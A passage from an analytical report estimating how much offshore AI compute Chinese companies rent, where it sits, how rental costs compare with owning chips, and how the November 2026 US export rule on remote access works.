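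Sources differ on what counts as access. Zakaria includes both rentals from general clouds and clusters built abroad for Chinese companies, and he also counts data centres inside the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats US sites as a separate loophole that Chinese companies are probably using, though much less is known about it. Estimates also depend on whether they include chips that an operator has announced but not installed. Counting all of Aolani's plan for ByteDance, for instance, would add about 83,000 H100e.

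ChinaTalk puts the offshore share at a fifth of total compute but a third of frontier compute because its frontier measure includes only installed chips in clusters of more than 2,000. Nearly all the rented compute meets that threshold, while domestic chips are more often in smaller clusters. On ChinaTalk's numbers, about 3.6 million H100e is usable for frontier training. Of that, 2.4 million is in China, which is only half of the country's domestic total of roughly 4.8 million H100e.

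A threshold of 2,000 chips is low for this purpose. At the speed assumed earlier, 2,000 H100s would take about four years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. INF Tech's cluster of 2,304 Blackwell chips meets the threshold but would still need about a year and a half. The third is best read as the rented share of compute in sizeable clusters, some of which are far too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

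In his April article, Zakaria took nearly the opposite view of how useful these chips are. He doubted that Chinese companies could use the remote pool for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending signals over long distances. That objection would apply to a training run split between countries, but not to one inside a single building in Johor.

### Three sites in Johor

Most of the known capacity is in Johor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, has identified overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. By ChinaTalk's count of the group's data, about 94 per cent of the compute at those sites is in three places in Johor. Two of them, Nusajaya and Kempas, belong to DayOne, which also has a campus on Batam. The third, MY06, belongs to Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the private-equity firm Bain Capital.

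Tracked capacity at sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants grew by about 0.7 million H100e between January and October 2026. If the total stock is at least that large and the three Johor sites hold 94 per cent of it, they have at least about 660,000 H100e, and the biggest has at least 220,000. The Institute for Progress places three-quarters of its estimate in South-East Asia, which amounts to 750,000 to 830,000 H100e. The two figures are reasonably close, although they may be based partly on the same data.

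The buildings exist, but it is less certain who rents them. DayOne earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that it describes only as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance, which fits other reporting about DayOne. Megaspeed, the Singaporean intermediary through which Alibaba reportedly gets access to Nvidia chips, was once due to rent 68.4 megawatts from Bridge in Malaysia. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 68.4 megawatts would run nearly 50,000 of them. However, the lease was only planned, so it does not establish how many chips Megaspeed installed there.

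The 94 per cent figure also reflects large sites more than rentals as a whole, because a research group can follow the construction of an enormous campus but not a start-up's rental of 64 chips in Frankfurt. Johor's share of rented compute is certainly lower once small and unreported leases are counted.

Data centres came to Johor partly for its relatively cheap electricity and connections to international submarine cables, according to UA.News. Citing Malaysia's digital ministry, it also reports that 16 of the country's 27 new data centres are in the state. Alibaba Cloud has three data centres there and three more around Kuala Lumpur. Chinese tenants also had a legal advantage, because until November 2026 a non-Chinese operator could import advanced chips into Malaysia without a US licence. The Carnegie Endowment judges that Chinese companies probably prefer third countries to the United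 States because Washington has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence within its own borders.

### Batam, Thailand, Singapore and beyond

Most of the tracked compute outside Johor is at Oracle's site on the Indonesian island of Batam, near Singapore. If the tracked total is not much above 0.7 million H100e, everything outside the three Johor sites adds up to only about 40,000 H100e. Indonesia also has the Jakarta cluster that INF Tech rents, which is about 5,300 H100e.

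The evidence for Thailand is mainly a White House accusation, reported by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the Beijing start-up Moonshot trained its model Kimi K3 there on banned US chips. Kimi K3 was among the strongest Chinese models of 2026, so if the accusation is correct, Thailand would be more important than its absence from Epoch AI's main sites suggests. The accusation does not specify how Moonshot got access to the chips. Moonshot could not legally buy them, but they might have been in Thailand lawfully and rented out lawfully, or someone might have diverted them there in breach of the export rules. An estimate that counts only ordinary leases would miss diverted chips.

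80,000 Hours places most rented compute in Malaysia and Singapore. But large clusters in Singapore are hard to find in the public record, and none of the main sites in ChinaTalk's account is there. Singapore's role in the trade is clearer from the companies involved, since Aolani and Megaspeed are both Singaporean. If a contract for chips in Johor is signed in Singapore, a summary can easily list those chips as compute in Singapore.

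If the Institute for Progress is right, about a quarter of the rented pool is outside South-East Asia, which would be 250,000 H100e or somewhat more. ByteDance has a cluster of advanced Nvidia chips in Norway, according to 80,000 Hours. The quarter also includes Datasection's business in Japan and Australia and whatever Chinese companies rent from clouds in Europe and the United States. This part of the estimate relies most on guesswork because there are so many possible hosts.

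### The Gulf

None of the estimates above identifies a cluster in the Gulf rented by Chinese users, and none of the leases described so far is for chips there. On this evidence, Chinese use of Gulf chips is feared but not documented. Gulf states feature often in American arguments about offshore compute because they have money, energy and ambitious plans for data centres.

The fear is about companies more than particular sites. In January 2024 the House select committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, over its links to Chinese firms. G42 had been a Huawei customer and later said it was removing the Chinese equipment from its systems. Its past business ties are a reason to look closely at who uses its chips, but they are not evidence that it has rented any to a restricted actor.

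The Gulf's legal position also differed from Malaysia's. Since late 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia or the Emirates, so Washington could set conditions on the users before any chips left. When the United States and the Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, they said they would regulate access to it together and reserve its compute for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. These terms limit who may operate the machines, but the public announcement did not list which customers an approved provider must refuse.

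The Saudi terms are less explicit. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The approvals require the companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department said that BIS would monitor compliance, but its announcement did not set out the requirements or name any excluded users. At 2.3 H100e a chip, each company's allowance is around 80,000 H100e, about the size of the cluster Aolani planned for ByteDance. Even if a Chinese company had secretly rented an entire allowance, the pool would be only about 7 per cent larger.

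### What limits growth

Each new cluster needs a powered building, a supply of chips and an operator willing to lease capacity to a Chinese tenant. Before the November rule, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI infrastructure, expected large Chinese cloud companies to double their overseas leasing to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, which implies they were leasing just under 2 gigawatts at the time of the forecast. That much power would run about 1.4 million H100s, close to the estimates of the rented pool, although some of it presumably goes to ordinary servers.

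The Institute for Progress expected much faster growth, with rented compute almost tripling by the end of 2027. Better chips explain part of the difference. A B200 draws up to about 1,000 watts, against 700 for an H100, but delivers 2.3 times the peak performance, so it uses around 40 per cent less power per H100e. If all of the additional 2 gigawatts ran chips like the B200, it would support another 2.3 million H100e. That makes the Institute's total of 2.8 million possible, but the SemiAnalysis power forecast suggests it would be reached two years later than the Institute expected. Meeting the Institute's date would also require adding about 150,000 H100e a month during 2027, compared with the 70,000 or so a month that the Johor and Batam sites added in 2026.

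The supply of chips depended on who was buying, since Chinese companies needed a licence even for data centres abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a House disclosure of 19 November reported by ChinaTalk. BIS returned all the applications without action, meaning it neither approved nor formally refused them.

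At one H100e per chip, those orders alone would have roughly doubled the compute Chinese companies use offshore. They also show that demand exceeds the rented supply, since two of the largest renters would have bought that many chips if Washington had let them. Both preferred owning a slightly older chip to waiting for more rented Blackwells. The applications do not prove that the companies had enough powered buildings ready for that many chips, because a company unsure of approval may ask for more than it can immediately use.

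Chinese tenants also compete with everyone else who wants compute. If Chinese companies rent about a million H100e, they hold around a ninth of the 9 million that King considers commercially available. Cloud companies have had little trouble finding other customers. 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon says it will not be able to meet demand in 2026 or 2027. An operator with a Blackwell cluster can therefore replace a Chinese tenant if another customer wants a cluster of that size in that place. Chips in a Johor data hall designed around one Chinese company's needs may be harder to rent out again than chips in Virginia.

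By late 2026 Washington's attitude had become the tighter limit. Oracle had reportedly agreed to rent Tencent 100,000 chips for five years, but according to ChinaTalk it dropped the deal in early November, shortly before the new rule appeared, after US officials voiced concern. If the chips were Blackwells, the lease covered about 230,000 H100e, nearly a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the pool. Bankers then began to reassess the financing for Aolani's ByteDance cluster, a person familiar with the matter said in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. With the rule in force, South-East Asia had more compute than its remaining customers wanted, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The Institute's and SemiAnalysis's forecasts both describe a market in which this had not happened.

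### The rented pool and a frontier training cluster

The pool of 1.2 million H100e is about as large as all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk. In theory, it could make up twelve clusters of 100,000 H100s, each large enough for a frontier training run. It is also larger than any single American training site. The campus Oracle has been building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was planned to hold the equivalent of more than 300,000 B300s, or roughly 700,000 H100e.

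Anthropic can decide how to divide its chips between research, training and serving customers, but the rented pool belongs to many operators, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and smaller developers each use part of it. No single Chinese laboratory has close to 1.2 million H100e to itself. The largest Johor site, with at least 220,000 H100e, is probably the closest match to an American frontier cluster, but that figure covers the whole site. Several tenants may share it, or one tenant's chips may be in separate buildings with links too slow for a single training run.

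Chinese models provide some evidence that the rented clusters are large enough to be useful. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found what he considers signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, which could have obtained those chips only by renting or smuggling. People in the industry cited in the Hindustan Times article said that China has several large domestic clusters of smuggled chips, including Blackwells, but that these fall far short of what training requires. The Carnegie Endowment also believes that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in South-East Asia.

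Large clusters are also the hardest part of the offshore supply to replace. The same industry insiders say Chinese companies have begun to look for capacity in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China, but they expect difficulty finding enough connected chips in one place to train a new model. Companies that need 100,000 chips have depended on a handful of sites, most of them in Johor, while those that need 500 can choose among hosts on several continents.

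## What rented compute costs compared with owned chips

An owner pays most of a chip's cost before using it, while a renter pays during use and doesn't keep the chip. Dividing the full cost of each option by the hours the chip does useful work gives a comparable hourly cost. At late-2026 prices, a Chinese company pays roughly the same per useful hour to rent an H100 offshore as to own one at home, but renting a Blackwell chip offshore can cost less than half as much as owning one at home.

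### The hourly cost of an owned chip

The largest cost of owning a chip is the purchase price, including the chip's share of the server. In September a seller in China asked 3.4 million yuan for a server with eight H100s, according to *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* by Shanghai Metals Market, a firm that reports commodity prices. That is about $64,000 a chip at the late November rate of 6.68 yuan to the dollar. It is a single quote, and the firm warns against treating it as the market level. If the chip runs for 24,000 hours, or 91 per cent of three years, the purchase price comes to $2.65 an hour.

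An owner also pays interest, electricity, rent for the space and wages:

owned cost per hour = (*P* + *I*) ÷ *H* + *m*

*P* is the purchase price, *I* the interest, *H* the hours of use, and *m* the hourly cost of power, space and staff. Interest at 8 per cent a year on a loan repaid evenly adds about 12 per cent to the price over three years and 20 per cent over five.

Running costs vary by site, so these rates are assumptions: $0.10 per kilowatt-hour for electricity, $0.15 an hour for each kilowatt of space, and $0.10 per chip-hour for staff and repairs. At these rates, an H100 that needs 1.4 kilowatts costs $0.45 an hour to run, and a Blackwell chip that needs 2 kilowatts costs $0.60. Even doubling the rates would matter less than a modest change in the chip's price.

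Data-centre space may be cheaper in China than abroad. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi of SemiAnalysis describe high vacancy and heavy price competition among Chinese data-centre developers in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). Across the wider Asia-Pacific region, scarcity pushed data-centre rents up noticeably in the third quarter of 2026, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026).

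An owner can also sell the chip afterwards. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, still sold for about 134,000 yuan ($20,000) in China in September, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*. If an H100 sold for as much after three years, its owner's cost would fall by about $0.84 an hour. A buyer can't count on that price, because it depends on how scarce advanced chips are in China by then.

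### The hourly cost of a rented chip

The host of a rented chip has all the same costs and recovers them, with a profit, through the contract price. A restricted tenant then has up to three further costs:

rented cost per hour = *R* × (1 + *k*) ÷ *u* + *D* ÷ *N*

*R* is the host's hourly price and *k* is the intermediary's margin. The tenant pays for every hour of the lease, so dividing by *u*, the share of hours in which the chip does useful work, gives the cost of a useful hour. *D* is the cost of moving the data, which is divided by *N*, the number of useful chip-hours in the whole job.

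The intermediary's margin is the hardest of these to establish. Datasection's accounts, for instance, show its revenue from the intermediary NauNau Japan but not what NauNau charges the final customer. A margin of 10 per cent is an assumption, and a company that rents directly from the host pays no such margin.

Moving data usually adds little to the total cost, because a large job spreads that expense over millions of chip-hours. Idle time costs far more, since a tenant whose chips work for only half the lease pays twice the contract rate for each useful hour.

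### Defining the offshore premium

Let *s* be the cost per chip-hour of renting offshore minus the cost per chip-hour of running an owned governed chip at home. Multiplying *s* by the planned chip-hours gives the most a company could save by running governed chips itself, before the cost of breaking their mechanisms. If *s* is zero or negative, tampering would not save the company money even if it were free.

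*s* is probably small, because both arrangements use the same kind of chip, and power, space and staff make up a minor part of the cost in either country. The host has to make a profit, but it may also buy in larger quantities, borrow more cheaply or keep its chips busier than a single company could. Malaysia has competitive land prices and cheaper labour than Singapore, according to the *Analysis Report on Computing Power Center Service Providers in Southeast Asia* (2026) from CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. Its data centres may therefore cost little more to run than Chinese ones.

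The rental premium *s* is negative when the host can buy chips much more cheaply than the restricted actor can. Until November, an operator in Johor could import Blackwells at the ordinary price, while a buyer in Shenzhen paid extra for smuggled ones. The rental premium can also be negative for a company that needs chips only briefly, because buying them means paying for years of use.

*s* is clearly positive when chips are cheap to buy and scarce to rent. Owning chips then protects a user from a host that can raise its prices at every renewal. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November that customers renewing multiyear Hopper chip rentals had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

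### Rental prices in late 2026

In mid-October, an index of H100 deals with neoclouds was $2.74 per chip-hour, while the median of 36 advertised offers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower figure is the better guide to what a large tenant pays, because advertised rates leave out negotiated discounts.

H100s were cheaper to rent inside China. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported in October that a provider in eastern China was offering 128 servers on a five-year lease for 84,000 yuan each a month, or $2.18 per chip-hour. A one-year lease cost 87,000 yuan, or $2.26 per chip-hour. A company that needs only H100s might therefore do better to rent them in China than to rent offshore or buy governed ones, if it can find enough.

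H200s cost more than H100s. In September a buyer in southern China budgeted 134,000 yuan a month to rent each eight-chip server, or $3.48 per chip-hour, and a five-year lease in inland Guizhou province cost $3.12 to $3.25 per chip-hour. The same kind of server cost 5.45 million yuan to buy, or about $102,000 a chip, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 SXM outright purchase price rises for three consecutive sessions*. For both the H100 and the H200, the purchase price equalled around 40 months of rent.

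Measures of Blackwell rental prices differ widely. Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that tracks more than 200 providers, put the B300 at $7.19 on 24 November, down from $7.72 at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Four days later, the B300's implied rental price was $10.85, after also falling that week, and the B200's was $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

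SpaceX, which rents out its surplus chips, cut its spot price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 to between $10 and $12 in November. It was offering other capacity, for delivery from early 2027, at around $5. These prices come from SemiAnalysis, as reported in IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026).

| Chip | Terms | Date (2026) | Price per chip-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
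| H100 | Neocloud transactions | Mid-October | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| H100 | Advertised median | Mid-October | $3.53 | EconoTimes |
| H100 | Five-year lease in China | October | $2.18 | Shanghai Metals Market |
| H200 | Spot budget in China | September | $3.48 | Shanghai Metals Market |
| H200 | Five-year lease in Guizhou | September | $3.12–3.25 | Shanghai Metals Market |
| B200 | Implied price | 28 November | $9.52 | EconoTimes |
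| B300 | Liquid Compute index | 24 November | $7.19 | The Business Times |
| B300 | Implied price | 28 November | $10.85 | EconoTimes |
| Blackwell | SpaceX, small clusters | November | $10–12 | IT之家 |
| Blackwell | SpaceX, early-2027 delivery | November | About $5 | IT之家 |

Shanghai Metals Market has published daily compute rental prices for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia since 1 September. These are public retail rates and exclude customised deals (*Launch of "SMM Southeast Asia Compute Rental Retail Price"*, 2026). They are useful for pricing a few servers in Johor, but not a 10,000-chip cluster ordered for one tenant, which is a customised deal. S&P Global Energy's daily assessments, introduced in December, cover only the United States.

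### The range of *s*

The purchase price of a Blackwell chip varies by the buyer's country much more than its rent does. In early December, an eight-chip B300 server cost about 22 million yuan on China's grey market and $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report. That is roughly $412,000 per chip in China, compared with $96,000 to $150,000 in the United States.

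The table below applies the two formulas to these prices, assuming in every case that the intermediary takes a 10 per cent margin and the chips are busy 91 per cent of the time. It leaves out resale value and the cost of data transport. Chips with strong governance mechanisms are not yet on sale, so the table uses the prices of ordinary chips instead.

| Case | Owned at home, per hour | Rented offshore, per hour | *s* |
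|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at the Chinese price, kept three years | $3.42 | $3.30 | −$0.12 |
| H100 at the Chinese price, kept five years | $2.36 | $3.30 | +$0.94 |
| B300 at US prices, rented at $7.19 | $5.09–7.60 | $8.66 | +$1.06 to +$3.57 |
| B300 at US prices, rented at $5 | $5.09–7.60 | $6.02 | −$1.58 to +$0.93 |
| B300 at the Chinese price, rented at $7.19 | $19.81 | $8.66 | −$11.15 |

For the H100, *s* is within a dollar of zero, and whether it is positive depends on how long the owner keeps the chip. For the B300, it depends on where the chip comes from. The two cases at US prices assume that Washington allows a Chinese company to buy Blackwells, which it does not. At the price such a company actually faces, *s* is about minus $11 for a chip kept three years and around minus $4 for one kept five. Most changes in the assumptions would not close a gap that large. Renting at EconoTimes'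 implied price of $10.85 would add about $4.40 to the rented cost, which would close the gap for a chip kept five years but not for one kept three.

These rents are market rates for a customer that any host would accept. Since November, a restricted actor may have to pay more or may find no host willing to sign a contract.

### Whether Chinese tenants pay more

A Chinese tenant might pay a surcharge for its host's legal risk. It might also get a discount, because ByteDance or Tencent can commit to thousands of chips for years. Published prices don't show whether Chinese tenants pay more or less than others. Shanghai Metals Market sorts its South-East Asian prices by chip, server type, length of commitment and country, but not by the tenant's nationality, and The Business Times gives one B300 price for all customers.

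Tencent reportedly has a three-year deal with Datasection, worth more than $1.2 billion, to rent much of a batch of 15,000 Blackwell chips. The deal was already producing revenue by March 2026. Tencent pays at least $3.04 per chip-hour if it rents all 15,000 chips, and at least $4.57 if it rents 10,000. According to Liquid Compute, B300s rented for $4.55 per chip-hour in November 2025, so the contract is not evidence of a large surcharge. The comparison is loose because the contract covers three years, while Liquid Compute's price probably reflects shorter commitments, which usually cost more.

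Prices diverged after the November rule. B300 rents inside China rose nearly 10 per cent between mid-November and early December, according to a reseller cited by Freedom Bunker, while Liquid Compute's index fell. One Shenzhen reseller said B300 servers had long been unavailable to buy or rent.

Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that neoclouds in the Asia-Pacific region outside China were trying to rent their surplus capacity to American customers. That surplus lowers the market price, but only for customers the hosts are still willing to serve. A restricted company could face a higher price even while the price index falls.

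### A 60-day training run

The Chinese developer whose engineers flew hard drives to Malaysia rented about 300 servers there. If each server had eight chips and the lease ran for 60 days, the developer paid for 3.46 million chip-hours (300 × 8 × 60 × 24). Those hours would cost $9.5 million at the October transaction price for H100s, or $12.2 million at the median advertised price. An intermediary taking 10 per cent would raise the lower figure to $10.4 million. These totals use late-2026 prices, so they are not an estimate of what the developer paid in early 2025.

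Buying the same 300 servers in China at 3.4 million yuan each would cost about $153 million, about 16 times the lower rental bill. A buyer that kept the chips busy for three years would get its money's worth, but one that used them for only 60 days a year would spend about $16.50 per chip-hour on the purchase and interest alone, six times the rent. For a job of this length, *s* is heavily negative unless the company has plenty of other work for the chips or can rent them out between runs.

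The trip adds little to the cost of renting. If tickets, hotels and 60 hard drives came to $50,000, they added about 1.4 cents per chip-hour. Leaving 2,400 rented chips idle for a day costs $158,000, more than three times as much as the trip, so the engineers' preparation in China probably saved far more than it cost.

Short leases are hard to arrange because few servers are available. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that in September one customer in China offered 90,000 yuan a month per server to lease 16 H100 servers for three months. Another offered 100,000 yuan, 15 per cent above the one-year rate, and still found none available.

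### A $2.5 billion cluster

The cluster of 36,000 B200s that ByteDance planned with Aolani in Malaysia was to cost more than $2.5 billion, including the systems around the chips, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026). For the owner, that is about $69,000 a chip, or roughly $2.90 an hour over 24,000 hours before running costs. Interest and the running costs assumed above raise it to $3.84 an hour.

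Aolani has to charge more than that to make a profit. If it adds 20 per cent and an intermediary adds another 10, the tenant pays $5.07 for each useful hour. ByteDance could run the same chips at home for $3.84 if it could buy them at Aolani's price, so *s* would be about $1.23.

That advantage disappears if chips cost ByteDance more at home. If each chip cost $96,000, 38 per cent above Aolani's price, owning and renting would cost the same and *s* would be zero. China's grey-market price for a B300 in December was more than four times that break-even price. The B300 is somewhat better than the B200, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

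| Useful hours per chip | Example | Purchase cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | Three years, busy under half the time | $5.79 |
| 24,000 | Three years, busy 91% of the time | $2.89 |
| 40,000 | Five years, busy 91% of the time | $1.74 |

An operator that expects only one tenant must recover its whole investment from that tenant. If it is confident of finding a second, it can charge the first less because it can spread the purchase cost over more rented hours.

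### Lease length, utilisation and chip generation

Long leases are usually much cheaper per hour than short ones. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared what data-centre companies earn per megawatt under leases of different lengths. Leases of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year, recent three-year leases more than $20 million, and five-year leases between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. At 2 kilowatts a chip, that is about $9.10 per chip per hour for the shortest leases and $2.20 to $4.30 for the five-year ones. Building the capacity costs $2 to $2.60 per chip per hour over the same five years, so the cheapest long leases leave the company little room for profit after it pays for power and staff.

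Some of that gap probably reflects when the companies signed. By autumn 2026, rents had risen that year by 120 per cent for the B200 and 160 per cent for the H200, according to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm, cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A five-year contract signed before the rise therefore looks cheap beside a short one signed after it. But long contracts were not always cheaper. In April, at the height of a shortage, the data firm Silicon Data found that some customers paid above the current rate to secure future supply (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

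By the end of November, rental prices had started to fall. An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year prices for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks. Another had just agreed three- to five-year Blackwell leases at up to 20 per cent below October's average, according to a report by The Information relayed in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. On-demand B200 prices fell by 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November. A tenant that signed a long lease in October still pays October's price, so two companies renting identical chips in the same building can have quite different values of *s*.

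Low utilisation raises the cost of both renting and owning, but a tenant can often adjust more easily. A company with steady work for its chips gains from owning them or taking a long lease. A company whose demand comes in bursts may do better paying $9 an hour for three months than $4 an hour for five years, if it can find a short lease when it needs one.

Newer chips do more work per hour, so they may be a better deal even at a higher hourly price. A B300 counts as about 2.3 H100e, so at $7.19 an hour it costs $3.13 per H100e-hour, slightly more than an H100 at $2.74. At those prices, the 60-day job above would cost $10.8 million on about 1,040 B300s, compared with $9.5 million on 2,400 H100s. At $5 an hour, a B300 would cost $2.17 per H100e-hour, clearly less than the H100.

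For buyers outside China, the newest chips offer the most performance for the money. The Institute for Progress calculated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that a dollar spent on H200s, which are Hopper chips, buys about 70 per cent as much training performance as a dollar spent on B300s, which are Blackwell chips. The two offered nearly equal performance per dollar for much of the work of serving users. If developers learn to train models with 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips process natively and Hopper chips don't, the H200's training figure falls to about 20 per cent.

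Inside China the order is reversed, and the newer chip costs more per unit of performance. A B300 costs about four times as much as an H200 but has 2.3 times the peak performance, so it comes to $179,000 per H100e, compared with $102,000 for the H200. Offshore access therefore saves a Chinese company the most on the newest chips, since it can find similar terms at home for older ones.

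## How US export rules treat remote access

US export controls govern the movement of goods, software and technology. Using a rented chip remotely doesn't move the chip, and for years BIS told companies that such use was outside its rules. The agency changed its position in November 2026, and suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents more than a small cluster to restricted actors. BIS also says that many earlier rentals were never allowed, which lawyers dispute.

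### Why a law about shipments left rentals open

The Export Administration Regulations cover three kinds of transaction. An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes who holds it or its purpose within one foreign country. When a company in Shenzhen runs a job on a server in Johor, none of these clearly takes place, because the owner keeps the server and the company receives only the results.

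In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export regulations. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The agency reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale. Similarly, BIS did not treat a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export unless the program itself, a key, or controlled technology left the server.

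BIS issued the opinion 13 years before the AI chip controls began and did not withdraw it. The controls therefore restricted the hardware used to train AI models without restricting the training itself.

### From October 2023 to the summer of 2026

In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement to advanced chips going to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule did not expressly mention renting (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips. Some of these chips were probably bound for China, but many went into data centres with Chinese tenants.

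The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that depended on the destination, and put new controls on some model weights (a trained model's parameters). A low-volume exception would have let each customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large data centres in most countries would have needed the US government's permission, whoever their tenants were.

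The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. In guidance that month, BIS recommended closer scrutiny of data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 7,000 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the decision not to enforce the rule left it unclear how much older policy had survived, because the rule had also written some earlier guidance into law.

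In January 2026 BIS set licensing terms for H200 sales to China, including customer checks meant to prevent unauthorised remote use. The terms applied only to chips sold under that policy, so they did not affect a Blackwell cluster that a Malaysian company already owned and rented out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies.

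On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists the sponsors of the Senate version, S. 3519, as Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The bill had not become law by 18 November. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again in both chambers.

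According to National Law Review, BIS clarified that some controls older than the Diffusion Rule were still in effect. BIS issued further guidance on 31 May 2026. Even so, most of the law firms that have written about the November rule say rental was permitted, or at least arguably permitted, before it.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Such a disagreement would matter for enforcement because BIS has to decide the licence applications.

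It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

The main new control is section 744.24 of the regulations. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau or Country Group D:5. Related software and technology need a licence on the same terms.

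The control applies in every foreign country and covers access through an intermediary. The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers to "direct or indirect access". If Tencent is the final user, a Tokyo-owned cluster would therefore still fall under the control, even though Datasection's contract is with NauNau Japan.

Access "for" a restricted company can include work by a non-Chinese firm. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule's preamble gives the example of a permitted customer that trains models for a company in a D:5 country or provides models to one. That could affect a Singaporean developer that rents 1,000 H100s and sells its model to a bank in Shanghai, although the preamble does not specify what share of the developer's business such sales must make up.

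BIS will review applications case by case but has not published the factors it will consider. It expects about a hundred more applications a year, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The usual licence exceptions and the *de minimis* principle do not apply. Under that principle, US rules normally ignore a foreign-made product that contains only a little controlled American content. BIS can also tell an individual supplier that a particular shipment needs a licence.

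### What a supplier is expected to know

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by failing to ask. To show it lacked knowledge, the supplier must now obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

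This extends one contract further than Nvidia's checks usually did. A server vendor would now find it hard to claim ignorance if it accepted the name of a local company, like the one the Chinese developer registered in Kuala Lumpur, without asking who owns it. According to the preamble, the ownership question is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

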